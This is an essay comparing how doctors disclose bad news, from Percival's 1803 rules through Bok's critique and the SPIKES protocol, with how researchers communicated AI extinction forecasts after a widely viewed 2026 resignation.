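# Medical truth-telling and breaking bad news as a model for communicating AI risk

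## What does it mean to treat an AI warning as medical bad news?

In medicine, bad news is information that seriously worsens a person's view of their own future. A cancer diagnosis is the standard case, and a scan showing that a treatment has stopped working is another. Doctors have argued for about two centuries over how much of this news to tell patients and in what words. Their debate has led to laws, protocols for the conversation, and studies of what happens to people after they hear it.

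In recent years, some AI researchers have given the public a forecast with some of the same features. They warn that AI systems may cause human extinction or the lasting collapse of civilization. Essays and forum threads have compared the two kinds of news, usually in passing. The comparison became harder to treat as a figure of speech in September 2026, when one such warning reached more than a hundred million screens within days.

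### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". In the passage reprinted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he went on to say that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard the same people "express fear privately".

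The post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and more than 150 million a day later, according to Emily Forlini of Fortune in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026). Earlier resignations over safety drew far fewer views. Her colleague Nick Lichtenberg, in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), reports 6.1 million for Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. He thinks a public already angry about data centers was ready to listen, and he points out that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. The size of the audience is therefore not evidence that the forecast is correct.

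The replies from inside the company carry more weight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Much of the coverage left out his view, reported by NDTV, that the risk from present models is low. He worries about a superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

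Coxon and Hubinger agreed, but their forecasts differed. Coxon gave a deadline about four years away without a probability, while Hubinger gave his personal estimate of the probability over ten years. A patient who heard "this could kill you by 2030" from one doctor and "more than one chance in ten over ten years" from a colleague would want to know which to plan by.

Other researchers broadly agreed. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors), wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an early and influential AI safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual and manageable transition,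 now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Critics disputed the forecast, and some suspected the companies of hyping their products.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed in part with Coxon. On 12 September he called on the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) quotes his reasoning that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. The passage paddo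 quotes from Amodei's essay excluded a halt to training.

Coxon meanwhile took the warning to several broadcasters. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) covered his interview with the television host Anderson Cooper on 9 September. Connor Markey's *One on One* (2026) covered his appearance on the podcast of Bret Baier of Fox News on the 10th. The BBC's Laura Kuenssberg then interviewed him, and on the 17th he appeared on the PBS News Hour, listed as PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026).

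The emphasis differed between outlets. TMZ's summary was that nobody need worry about AI wiping out the world "yet". The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that Coxon said on the BBC there was "a strong chance" that humanity would end in the near term unless development slowed soon. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about today's systems and the second is about what may follow them. But a viewer who caught only one would have come away with a very different idea of the danger from a viewer who caught only the other.

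Coxon described three years of work at both companies, but he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only a few months earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed him, speaking in a News Hour segment carried by the public broadcaster TPT. His short stay limits what he could have seen at Anthropic first-hand, but that would matter more if he had been the only witness. His central claim was about what people at the labs believe, and several of them confirmed it under their own names. He also told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, which weakens the suspicion that he was talking up the company's value.

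Forlini had a different objection. She thought the posts left people "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", and she described a friend, an arts reporter, asking in a group chat what to do about the coming apocalypse. She complained that Coxon named no project to shut down, proposed no law and offered no documents. That is slightly unfair, because he did raise the idea of a temporary ban, but a ban is something for governments to impose, not individuals like her friend. The friend lacked what risk communication researchers call efficacy, the belief that an available action works and that one can take it oneself.

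### What counts as bad news

The usual medical definition of bad news, given above, goes back to the oncologist Robert Buckman. Under this definition, how bad the news is depends on how it changes the hearer's view of the future, so the same fact can be terrible for one person and minor for another. A slight permanent tremor in the left hand may barely trouble a retired accountant but end a violinist's career. A doctor therefore cannot tell how bad the news is from the test result alone. The news also does not have to be certain. Hearing "There is a shadow on the scan and we need to find out what it is" already changes how a person sees the coming years.

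An AI warning can meet this definition, though not for everyone who hears it. Researchers who had traded extinction estimates for years learned little about their own future from Coxon's thread. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people discovered that week that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction, sometimes at 10% or 20% and sometimes far higher. The information was already public. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk, and he has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. But public information can still be news to the people it affects, just as a doctor wouldn't assume that a patient had heard of an illness because it appeared in every textbook.

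Doctors also separate a diagnosis, which identifies what is wrong now, from a prognosis, which forecasts how the illness will go, usually in terms of probability. Most of what the AI researchers offered that week was a prognosis about systems that do not exist yet.

### Lying, keeping quiet and asking permission

People often use the word "honesty" for three different obligations. Truth-telling, in the narrow sense, means not lying. Disclosure means telling a person a material fact about their situation, whether or not they asked. Informed consent is permission a person gives after hearing the material risks of a course of action and the alternatives to it.

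Suppose a man comes in with a cough and a scan shows a tumour in his lung. If the doctor tells him he has an infection, she has lied. If she tells him only that she would like to run more tests, that may be true, but she has failed to disclose what she knows. If she tells him plainly that he has cancer and then books him for surgery without mentioning that some patients die during the operation or that radiotherapy is an option, she has been truthful and has disclosed the diagnosis, but she doesn't have his informed consent.

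Consent and bad news can also occur without each other. A healthy volunteer in a drug trial has to hear the risks before agreeing, but that conversation may include no bad news about the volunteer's future. A patient with an untreatable disease may receive terrible news and have no medical decision to make.

All three obligations rest on autonomy, a person's ability and right to run their own life by their own values. A man who does not know he is dying cannot decide how to spend the time he has left. Paternalism, by contrast, overrides or bypasses a person's choice for their own good. Two limits on disclosure are still debated in medicine. Therapeutic privilege is a doctor's claimed right to withhold information because hearing it would seriously harm the patient. The right not to know allows patients to refuse information about themselves. Either can leave the patient uninformed, but the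 doctor decides in the first case and the patient in the second. When the bad news concerns a hospital's own conduct, the duty of candour requires the organisation to tell people that it has harmed them or may have done so.

The distinctions help in reading the September exchange, because the people involved were complaining about different things. Coxon's charge that executives soften their language in public is mainly one of poor disclosure, since careful phrasing can hide a fear without stating anything false. Amodei went further and alleged a breach of truth-telling, telling an interviewer for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied". When Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", his complaint was closer to one about consent, because the companies are taking a risk with other people's lives. Candour can repair the first two failings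 but does much less for the third. Hubinger's reply was about as frank as a corporate researcher's can be, but a reader who objected to the gamble would still object after reading it.

### AI as a terminal condition

Some people who expect an AI catastrophe already talk about it the way patients talk about illness. Ozy Brennan interviewed several of them for the magazine Asterisk, choosing people who believe superintelligence will arrive soon but are calm about it. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Brennan's post, quotes Matthew Gray, a board member at Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the community working on existential risk. "I was born with a terminal condition," Gray said, meaning aging. He has since developed multiple sclerosis, and he counts AI as a third condition. He said he doesn't worry much about the multiple sclerosis because he is "pretty sure the robots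 will kill me first".

Brennan objected, citing an actuarial table, that someone who can expect another 47 years of life has good reason to be upset at learning that only five remain. The interviewees thought this naive. A car accident, cancer or nuclear war could have taken those 47 years at any time, so Brennan's life had always been precarious. They agreed that the probabilities matter and that certain death in five years is worse than an even chance of dying before the 47 years are up. They claimed that AI risk is a much worse version of a familiar problem.

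Their argument works best for the fear of one's own death. A reader who commented under the post raised two difficulties it doesn't address. The first is uncertainty. Someone who knew they had only a few years left could drop everything else to finish the work that mattered, but someone who only fears this still has to find a job. The second is that extinction would remove a comfort dying people often have, the thought that others will remember them or carry on their work. Patients with an uncertain prognosis know the first difficulty well, but the second has no obvious counterpart in cancer care.

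Medical language also appears in the policy debate. Describing where Amodei and Coxon disagreed, paddo wrote that Amodei had accepted the diagnosis and prescribed the opposite treatment. The metaphor makes Amodei a physician without argument, although he runs one of the companies whose products are the suspected cause of the disease. It also leaves out the patient.

### What doctors owe, and who might owe it to the public

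The comparison between an AI warning and medical bad news depends partly on what doctors owe their patients when the news is bad. The answer has changed a great deal over time. It covers whether a doctor must tell the patient, what may excuse silence, and how to deliver the news. Doctors now have step-by-step guides for delivering it, such as the SPIKES protocol.

Another question is whether anyone owes the public what a doctor owes a patient. A doctor's duties grow out of a relationship. The patient came to the clinic, the doctor examined them, and the two will usually meet again. People who came across Coxon's thread had not gone to Coxon for advice. Candidates for the doctor's role include the companies that hold the most information, the governments that could act on it, and individual researchers such as Coxon and Hubinger. Each has a different connection to the public and different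 reasons to speak or stay quiet. The patient's role is also hard to fill. A surgeon will not operate on a patient who refuses, but a member of the public who refuses the risk of advanced AI still lives with whatever the companies build.

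## Why did doctors stop hiding the truth from patients?

For most of the history of Western medicine, doctors thought it good practice to keep a grim prognosis from the patient. The duties described above, to disclose a diagnosis and to get informed consent before treatment, became ordinary only in the second half of the twentieth century. *The Truth about Truth-Telling in American Medicine*, by Sisk, Frankel and colleagues, describes deliberate withholding as the accepted norm for most of American history. The doctors who withheld had reasons, and anyone arguing for softening warnings about AI would probably give the same ones.

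### The written rules

The oldest advice to hide the truth from patients is traditionally attributed to Hippocrates. *Truth Telling in Culturally Diverse World* (Jotkowitz, Glick and Guzendheit, 2023) quotes him instructing physicians to conceal "most things from the patient while you are attending him", because many patients had taken a turn for the worse after hearing a forecast. Nearly every later defence of concealment depends on some version of this claim that hearing a prognosis can harm patients. Doctors who considered telling patients the truth tended to drop the idea. According to the BMJ editorial *Talking to patients about cancer*, the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered it in 1672, but he feared it would damage medical practice and did not expect other doctors to adopt it.

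English-speaking doctors took their written rule on giving bad news from *Medical Ethics* (1803), by the Manchester physician Thomas Percival. He told them not to be "forward to make gloomy prognostications". They should warn the patient's friends of real danger, and the patient only "if absolutely necessary". Even then, somebody else should do it if possible, since the doctor ought to be "the minister of hope and comfort to the sick". Percival also thought gloomy forecasts smacked of "empiricism", which then meant quackery, because they magnified the importance of the doctor's services. In September, critics similarly suspected AI companies of hyping their products with talk of extinction.

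Percival printed objections to the rule in a long note. The moralist Thomas Gisborne wanted him to add "as far as truth and sincerity will admit". Gisborne thought a doctor did not have to volunteer his opinion of the danger, but must never make it sound smaller than he believed it was: "He is at liberty to say little; but let that little be true." Samuel Johnson thought it wrong to lie to a sick man for fear of alarming him. He argued that the liar cannot be sure what effect the truth would have had, and he suspected that doctors had often told him this kind of lie.

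Percival replied that a doctor owes the truth both to himself, as a matter of integrity, and to the patient, as a matter of justice. But the patient has a right to the truth only while it does him good. If the father of a large family asks a question and the honest answer might kill him, his right to that answer is "suspended, and even annihilated", because the answer would injure him, his family and the public. The only remaining reason not to lie is the doctor's own scruples, which Percival thought a good man would give up. He allowed this only in real emergencies, which he thought were rare.

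The American Medical Association copied the rule almost word for word into its 1847 *Code of Medical Ethics* but left out the argument. The passage on prognosis omits both Gisborne's qualification and the remark that justified lies are rare. The drafters added a warning that a physician's words or manner can shorten a sick person's life, and made it "a sacred duty" to avoid anything that might depress the patient's spirits. Another article required patients to obey prescriptions promptly, without letting their "own crude opinions" interfere. According to Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine*, the code contained nothing about dealing honestly with patients until 1980.

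A few doctors dissented. Jotkowitz and colleagues mention Worthington Hooker, a nineteenth-century physician who disputed the assumption that truth harms patients and thought lying to them morally unacceptable. In 1903 Richard Cabot of Massachusetts General Hospital reported on his own attempts to practise medicine truthfully, and concluded that lies did more harm than the truth. He had only his own patients as evidence and no comparison group, but he had tried to test a belief that his colleagues took on trust. They were slow to follow him. Cox and Fritz (2016), in *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies*, quote a doctor named Collins, who wrote in 1927 that "every physician should cultivate lying as a fine art".

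### Two surveys, sixteen years apart

By the middle of the century there was evidence that many patients wanted the truth. In 1950, Time magazine reported on a study in which two doctors, William Kelly and Stanley Friesen, questioned 200 people, half of them with cancer. Of the 100 cancer patients, 89 preferred to know their diagnosis. Since 85 of the 100 said they already knew it, some may have been endorsing what had already happened to them, but the result still casts doubt on the idea that patients would rather be spared.

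Doctors mostly continued to keep bad news from patients. In a survey of 444 Philadelphia physicians described by CancerNetwork, most did not regularly discuss a cancer diagnosis with the patient. One physician described an apparently healthy man who learned that he had cancer, lost interest in life, declined rapidly and died. The habit was just as strong in Britain. *Telling the patient* (1995) describes how the eminent cardiologist Paul Wood rebuked a student in 1960 for mentioning an enlarged heart at the bedside. Doctors at the time called a cancer a lump and didn't tell patients their blood pressure readings.

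The best-known survey followed in 1961, when Donald Oken asked doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago what they told cancer patients. CancerNetwork reports that about 90% preferred not to disclose the diagnosis. Later accounts usually put his sample at 219. *Talking to patients about cancer* overstates the result as 90% of surgeons in the United States, although Oken studied the staff of a single hospital.

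In 1977, Novack and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. This time, 97% of those who answered preferred to tell cancer patients their diagnosis (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979).

Only 264 of the 699 doctors answered, or about 38%, and those who were proud of their candour may have been more likely to reply. But this can't explain the whole change. Even if all 435 who didn't reply opposed telling patients, about 37% would have been in favour, still more than three times the share Oken's figure implies. The surveys also covered different hospitals, so some of the gap may reflect differences between Chicago doctors and university doctors rather than a change over time. And both questionnaires recorded what doctors said they preferred, which may differ from what they did in practice.

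In both surveys, doctors named clinical experience as the main influence on their policy, yet the doctors of 1961 concealed cancer and the doctors of 1977 disclosed it. Patients probably hadn't changed that much. More likely, neither group had learned much from experience, since doctors who never told patients couldn't see how they would have taken the news, and those who always did had nothing to compare it with. The later group also gave more weight to medical school and hospital training, and thought themselves less likely to change their minds. The 97% is therefore good evidence that the profession's norm had reversed, but poor evidence that the new norm was better for patients, which has to be established by studying patients.

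### What changed in between

Better treatment is the most obvious possible explanation. In 1961 doctors had little to offer for many cancers beyond surgery and radiotherapy. By 1977 drug combinations were curing many children with leukaemia and many people with Hodgkin's disease. Bad news is easier to give when there is a plan, and patients facing months of chemotherapy need to know what it is for.

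But if better treatment were the main cause, doctors elsewhere should have started telling patients as their treatments improved. *In the Literature* (1999) describes a 1991 study of 1,171 Italian women with operable breast cancer, one of the more treatable kinds. Only 47% said anyone had told them they had cancer. A quarter of their doctors admitted giving inaccurate information, and others may have believed they had told a patient who had not understood. Surgeons could treat these women, yet about half apparently went through treatment without knowing it was for cancer.

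The other explanations concern patients' rights and wishes. American courts began to require that patients understand the risks of a treatment before agreeing to it. Researchers running drug trials needed consent too, which was hard to get for a cancer drug if the patient had been told he had an infection. In 1969 the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross published her interviews with dying patients, many of whom had worked out the truth and wanted to talk about it. In 1973 the American Hospital Association adopted a Patient's Bill of Rights that included the right to information about one's own diagnosis.

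The truth was also harder to hide in hospitals. A family doctor working alone could keep up a false story for months, but a hospital patient meets several doctors and nurses, any of whom can contradict it. A doctor writing in Hektoen International calls deception under these conditions hazardous, and points out that the family learned the truth anyway from the death certificate.

No study separates these causes, and they reinforced one another. Patients' wishes are the one factor that probably did not change much, as the 1950 figures suggest, but doctors increasingly had to take those wishes into account. Most of the doctors who replied to Novack's questionnaire were already following the rule about honesty three years before the American Medical Association added it to its code.

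The shift toward telling patients the truth was not universal. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), a JAMA study, found that Korean-American and Mexican-American subjects were more likely than African-American and European-American ones to want the family to handle medical decisions. It recommended that doctors ask each patient whether they want to receive the information themselves. *Disclosing the Truth*, a review of doctors' reasons for staying silent, reports that non-disclosure still dominates everyday practice in various countries. Even in the United States, about 10% of nearly 1,900 doctors admitted in a survey for the journal Health Affairs that they sometimes lied to patients, and around a third did not fully agree that they should disclose serious medical errors, according to BioEdge's *Doctors not always honest with patients*. The old argument that silence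 is kind to patients does not excuse doctors who hide their own mistakes.

### Bok against the older case

The philosopher Sissela Bok published the best-known argument against these lies in 1978, in a book on lying in public and private life. She begins from the presumption, as Cox and Fritz summarise it, that a lie needs a reason and telling the truth does not. Doctors therefore have to justify deceiving the sick, and she thought their usual justifications failed. She argued that most patients want to know, that doctors exaggerate the harm of telling them, and that doctors overlook the harm of lying. Deceived patients cannot choose a treatment or settle their affairs, and patients who learn that doctors lie have less reason to believe the next doctor they see.

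Percival quotes an argument for deceiving patients from the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson that is better than the Hippocratic one. Hutcheson argued that deception does no wrong when the people concerned do not regard it as an injury. He noted that nobody blames a doctor for cheering up a dejected patient with false hopes, and that the patient does not reproach him afterwards. On this view, patients have in effect given doctors standing permission to deceive them. The argument is good if that permission exists, but Bok's first point defeats it as a general policy, because most patients refused permission when someone finally asked them.

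Oliver Wendell Holmes, the physician and writer, made a different case in his *Valedictory Address* to Harvard's medical graduates in 1858. He called lying the great temptation of the profession, and said that an unnecessary visit or prescription was itself a lie. But he compared deceit to arsenic, a poison that a doctor may sometimes give for the patient's benefit but never for his own. He asked the graduates whether, if a schoolhouse were on fire, they would get the children downstairs "under any convenient pretence" or tell them the exact truth and have a score of them crushed on the stairs.

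In one of Holmes's own cases, a young man from a distant town came to have his chest examined and said he wanted to know the result. Holmes found advanced tuberculosis. When the man asked whether there were tubercles, Holmes said yes, and the man and his wife broke down and would not be comforted. The man died within six weeks. It turned out that he had held back a letter in which his own physician asked Holmes not to give him an opinion. Holmes never doubted that "his own folly and my telling him the naked truth" had killed him early.

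There is little reason to agree with him. By Holmes's own account, the man's lungs were full of cavities and death was "waiting at the door". Later in the same speech he warned the graduates about prognosis, because he had seen doctors give up on patients who then lived for years. If doctors are that bad at predicting when a patient will die, Holmes could not know that this one had died early. The Philadelphia doctor's story about the man who lost interest in life has the same weakness. As Johnson had already pointed out, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

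The schoolhouse example is harder to dismiss. Bok's objections hardly apply to it, because the children lose no choice that matters to them and will learn about the fire as soon as they are outside. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, a modern defender of occasional lies, has used a similar medical example. A badly weakened child who survived a plane crash asks the doctor about parents who died in it. The doctor says they are fine, intending to tell the truth when the child is stronger. Many people who reject the Chicago doctors' policy would accept this lie. It is tolerable because it is short, the child can't yet do anything with the information, and the doctor means to correct it. Concealing a cancer diagnosis meets none of these conditions. Neither does concealing a ten-year forecast about AI, although Holmes's example involves a frightened crowd and so looks at first like the better fit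 for a public warning.

In June 1979, three months after JAMA published the second survey, a doctor replied to the new consensus in Newsweek. Lipkin (1979), *On Telling Patients the Truth*, argued that it is usually impossible to tell a patient the whole truth. Some cancers have a cure rate of 99% and others less than 1%, so the word "cancer" can mean a death sentence for one patient and a nuisance for another. Lipkin described a philosopher who asked for the truth, then said the one thing he would not want to know about was cancer, because he had watched his mother die of it over two years. Lipkin judged a deception by whether the doctor meant it to benefit the patient or himself.

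His point about words is sound, but it does not support his conclusion. Bok distinguishes truth, which nobody fully possesses, from truthfulness, which only requires people to try to convey what they believe. A doctor who worries that a patient will misunderstand "cancer" has a reason to explain which cancer it is. The philosopher's case is different because he had said what he did not want to hear, and a doctor who withholds it is respecting his choice.

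Much of what remains of Lipkin's case depends on knowing the patient, since he thought good physicians could usually work out what each person wanted and needed. Björk and Hirsch (2024), in *An "ethics of strangers"?*, allow that a doctor who knows a patient well might sometimes override a stated wish for the sake of the patient's deeper values, for instance by sharing a fact that the patient asked not to hear but that would probably change the patient's decision. Between strangers, they call the same conduct "plain and bad paternalism, full stop". Nobody who speaks to the public about AI knows the audience the way a family doctor knows a patient, so they can't use the best remaining defence of medical paternalism.

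### Is keeping quiet as bad as lying?

Gisborne's rule, to say little but let it be true, still describes how many careful people behave. Cox and Fritz argue that the rule is too lenient. They give the example of three patients who have recovered from pneumonia and are due for a chest X-ray in six weeks. The doctor tells Cook that the X-ray is to check that the pneumonia has cleared, and tells Dobbs that it is also to look for an underlying cancer. The doctor tells Evans both of these things, and adds that a CT scan might be better at finding a cancer, but advises against it because of the radiation.

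Nobody has lied to Cook, but he has a false idea of what the appointment is for. He might reasonably skip it if he feels well by then, which he would be less likely to do in Dobbs's position. The case also shows why "tell the patient everything" is a useless rule, since a doctor could keep giving Evans facts until he stopped listening. An omission matters when the missing fact is relevant to the patient, as the possibility of cancer plainly is.

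To compare lying with silence, Cox and Fritz then imagine two students who need practice at inserting a cannula, a thin tube that goes into a vein. One patient asks whether the student has done it before, and the student falsely says yes. The other patient doesn't ask and wrongly assumes that his student has experience, and she lets him think so. Both patients consent with the same false belief, and both students wanted that result. Cox and Fritz conclude that the two deceptions are morally equivalent when the motives and consequences match. They would judge both by Bok's test of publicity, which means considering whether there was a truthful alternative, the moral arguments on each side, and what a jury of reasonable people would say.

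Other philosophers disagree. Some say that a liar creates a false belief while a silent person only leaves one in place. Piers Benn and Jennifer Jackson argue that lies do more damage to trust in general. Cox and Fritz answer that concealment can damage a patient's trust in a doctor just as badly. But their example overlooks one difference. A lie stopped the first patient when he tried to find out, whereas the second could still have asked and received an honest answer. People can only ask if they know there is something to ask about, though, and Cook doesn't.

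A statement can also deceive when every word of it is true. Percival tells admiringly of Lady Russell, who lost one daughter in childbirth in 1711 while another was also confined for childbirth. When the surviving sister anxiously asked for news, Lady Russell, who had just seen the dead woman in her coffin, answered, "I have seen your sister out of bed to-day." This seems no more honest than a lie, though it may well have been kind. Like the schoolhouse, it was meant to last only until the hearer was stronger.

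Coxon complains of this kind of conduct in executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private. If Cox and Fritz are right, avoiding false statements would not clear these executives of deception if they meant the public to think the danger was smaller than they believed. Coxon's posts could not prove that intention. Cox and Fritz also adopt Benn's condition that concealment is deceptive only where people could reasonably expect the speaker to reveal the fact. Patients can expect that of their doctors, but anyone who accuses an AI company of deceiving the public by silence has to show that the company owed people the information.

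## What do the protocols tell a doctor to do, and do they work?

By the end of the 1970s most American doctors said they would tell a patient about cancer, but few had learned how to do it. In 1998 Baile, Buckman and colleagues polled about 500 people at a symposium on communication skills, held during a large cancer conference (*SPIKES*, 2000). About three quarters broke bad news at least five times a month, yet 42% had neither taken a course in it nor sat in while a colleague did it, and only 26% had a consistent plan. For 58%, the hardest part was being honest without taking away hope. These people cared enough about the subject to attend, so the average oncologist was probably less prepared.

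Doctors also had ordinary human reasons to put off the conversation. The psychologist Abraham Tesser and others had found in experiments that people delivering bad news feel anxious and expect blame, which makes them reluctant to speak, especially if the hearer already seems upset. According to CancerNetwork, Buckman told oncologists that the aim was to "put space between us (the messenger) and the message", so that the doctor could still support the patient however bad the news was.

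Robert Buckman published an early version of the method in a 1992 book. In 2000, he and Baile's group published a version for cancer patients with six steps: Setting, Perception, Invitation, Knowledge, Emotions and Strategy. The doctor finds out what the patient already knows, gives as much information as the patient wants, offers support, and agrees on a plan with the patient.

### One consultation, step by step

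Suppose Ruth had breast cancer four years ago and has now had back pain for a month. She thinks she strained a muscle moving furniture. An MRI shows that the cancer has returned and spread to her spine.

The Setting step starts before Ruth arrives. Her doctor rereads the scan report, decides what he will say first, and rehearses what he will do if she cries or gets angry. He finds a private room, puts tissues within reach and silences his pager. He asks whether Ruth would like her husband with her. He sits down with no desk between them and tells her how long the appointment will last. Some of this may matter less than the protocol implies. Patients who hear bad news by telephone seem to be no more anxious or depressed afterwards than those who hear it in person, although the comparison rests on only a few hundred people.

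The next step is Perception. Baile and colleagues sum up this step and the one after it as "before you tell, ask". The doctor might ask, "What is your understanding of the reasons we did the MRI?" Ruth answers that it was a precaution and that she expects to need physiotherapy. He now knows the news will come as a shock. If she had said she was lying awake worrying that the cancer was back, he could have begun by telling her she was right to worry.

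In the Invitation step he asks whether she wants all the details or an outline that leaves more time for discussing treatment. Most patients want everything, but Baile and colleagues treat avoiding information as a legitimate way of coping. If Ruth didn't want the details, he would offer to answer questions later or to talk to a relative. They suggest raising the matter when the doctor orders the test. Asking then also avoids a problem they don't mention, which is that after the scan a patient may guess from the question that the result is bad.

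He gives her the news only now, in the Knowledge step. He starts with a warning, such as "Unfortunately, I've got some bad news to tell you", because this may soften the shock and help her take in what follows. Then he says, "The pain isn't from a muscle. The breast cancer has come back, and it has spread to the bones in your spine." He says "spread" instead of "metastasized", and he stops to see what she has understood before adding anything. Baile and colleagues warn against being too blunt, for example by telling a patient that "unless you get treatment immediately you are going to die", because patients may feel abandoned and later blame the doctor. They also rule out "There is nothing more we can do for you", which is nearly always false, since doctors can still treat pain and other symptoms.

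Ruth says nothing and looks at the floor. In the Emotions step the doctor notices the reaction, works out what she is feeling and why, and gives her a little time. Then he says something that connects the feeling to its cause, such as "I can tell you weren't expecting to hear this." If he can't read her silence, he asks what she is thinking. He doesn't go on until she is calmer. In the 1998 poll 52% of the doctors expected this step to be the hardest, far more than chose any other step.

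The last step is Strategy. He asks whether she is ready to talk about treatment or would rather come back on Thursday. She wants to go on, so he describes the options and asks what matters most to her. She says she wants to be well enough for her daughter's wedding in June, which gives them something realistic to hope for even though a cure is unlikely. Before she leaves, he checks what she has understood. In an interview for The ASCO Post's *Breaking Bad News Badly Can Add to Upset*, Baile recommended asking patients what they will tell their families when they get home, because patients tend to answer "Did you understand?" with a polite yes. Ruth replies that she'll tell her husband the radiotherapy will get rid of the cancer. The doctor has to explain that it should ease the pain, but the cancer will still be there. Patients often overestimate what a treatment can do, and without this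 question he would have sent her home with a false hope he never meant to give.

### Why the steps come in this order

Baile and colleagues compare the protocol to resuscitation, in which each task depends on the one before. The comparison is a little overstated, and they allow that some conversations don't need every step. But the order makes sense. The doctor has to ask what the patient expects before he can choose his words. He has to find out how much she wants to know before he tells her, because he can't take it back. And he should respond to her distress before discussing treatment, because a person in shock won't take in drug schedules.

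Of the steps in the protocols, doctors seem to skip most often the questions they should ask before giving the diagnosis. *Differences in the Communication of Cancer Diagnoses by Different Health Professionals*, a survey of patients, found low scores for these questions and for help with emotions afterwards. The two may be linked, as the researchers suggest. A doctor who never learned that a patient expected good news will find it hard to understand why the patient is so upset.

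### Words for uncertainty and strong feeling

Alongside SPIKES, doctors use several smaller tools that suit any difficult conversation. The simplest is ask-tell-ask. The doctor asks what the patient knows or wants to know, tells them one thing in plain words, and asks what they made of it. This condenses the Perception, Invitation and Knowledge steps into a loop that takes a minute or two, which the doctor can repeat for each new piece of information.

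Baile and colleagues describe three ways to respond to a patient's emotions. An empathic statement names the feeling or shares it ("I was also hoping for a better result"). An exploratory question invites the patient to say more ("Could you tell me what you're worried about?"). A validating response tells the patient that the reaction is normal. All three are harder than they sound, because doctors are used to fixing things. Baile told The ASCO Post that when patients cry, doctors tend to offer reassurance, such as "I've seen lots of miracles", which rarely works and doesn't sound genuine. By saying "I wish the news were better", the doctor shares the patient's hope, but the word "wish" makes clear that the hope won't come true.

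Palliative care doctors, who treat symptoms and support people with serious illness, often advise patients to hope for the best and prepare for the worst. Ruth's doctor might say, "I hope this treatment holds the cancer for years. I'd also like us to plan for what you would want if it doesn't." He can say this without knowing which will happen. The advice is useful because hope and planning seem to compete. Patients may fear that making a will means giving up, and doctors may put off the subject for the same reason. But a patient may hear only the first half of the advice, so the doctor has to follow up by helping the patient prepare.

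Researchers at the University of Wisconsin developed the best case/worst case diagram to help surgeons talk with frail older patients who face a sudden decision about major surgery. For a man of 84 with a perforated bowel, the surgeon draws one vertical line for surgery and another for comfort care without surgery. On each line, a star at the top marks the best case, a box at the bottom marks the worst, and an oval in between marks what the surgeon thinks is most likely. She describes each outcome as a story. With surgery, the best case might be several weeks in hospital followed by a nursing home, and the worst might be death in intensive care after several complications. Without surgery, he might have a few days with his family at best, or die within hours.

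A standard consent discussion would give him separate percentages for pneumonia, stroke and kidney failure, and leave him to work out what they add up to. The diagram shows him that even the best case after surgery doesn't include going home, which may be the only fact he needs. The diagram is also more honest than a single forecast, given how badly doctors predict when a patient will die. But the surgeon decides where to put the oval, and the patient can't check it.

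### What training changes

Baile's group first tested their protocol on doctors. Oncologists and trainees filled in a questionnaire before and after a workshop on it, and most of their confidence ratings rose. There was no comparison group, and people usually feel more confident after a course. Baile and colleagues acknowledged that the protocol did not come entirely from data and that nobody yet knew whether patients would find it useful.

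The evidence on doctors has since improved. Johnson and Panagioti (2018), in *Interventions to Improve the Breaking of Bad or Difficult News by Physicians*, pooled 17 controlled studies of training for doctors and medical students. Observers, who were often actors playing patients, rated the trained groups 0.74 standard deviations higher, which means the average trained participant did better than about 77% of untrained ones. Participants' confidence rose by 0.60 standard deviations. These are large effects for courses that mostly lasted less than a day, and in one case only ten minutes. But the results varied a great deal between studies, and most of the measurements came soon after the course, so they don't show whether the skills lasted.

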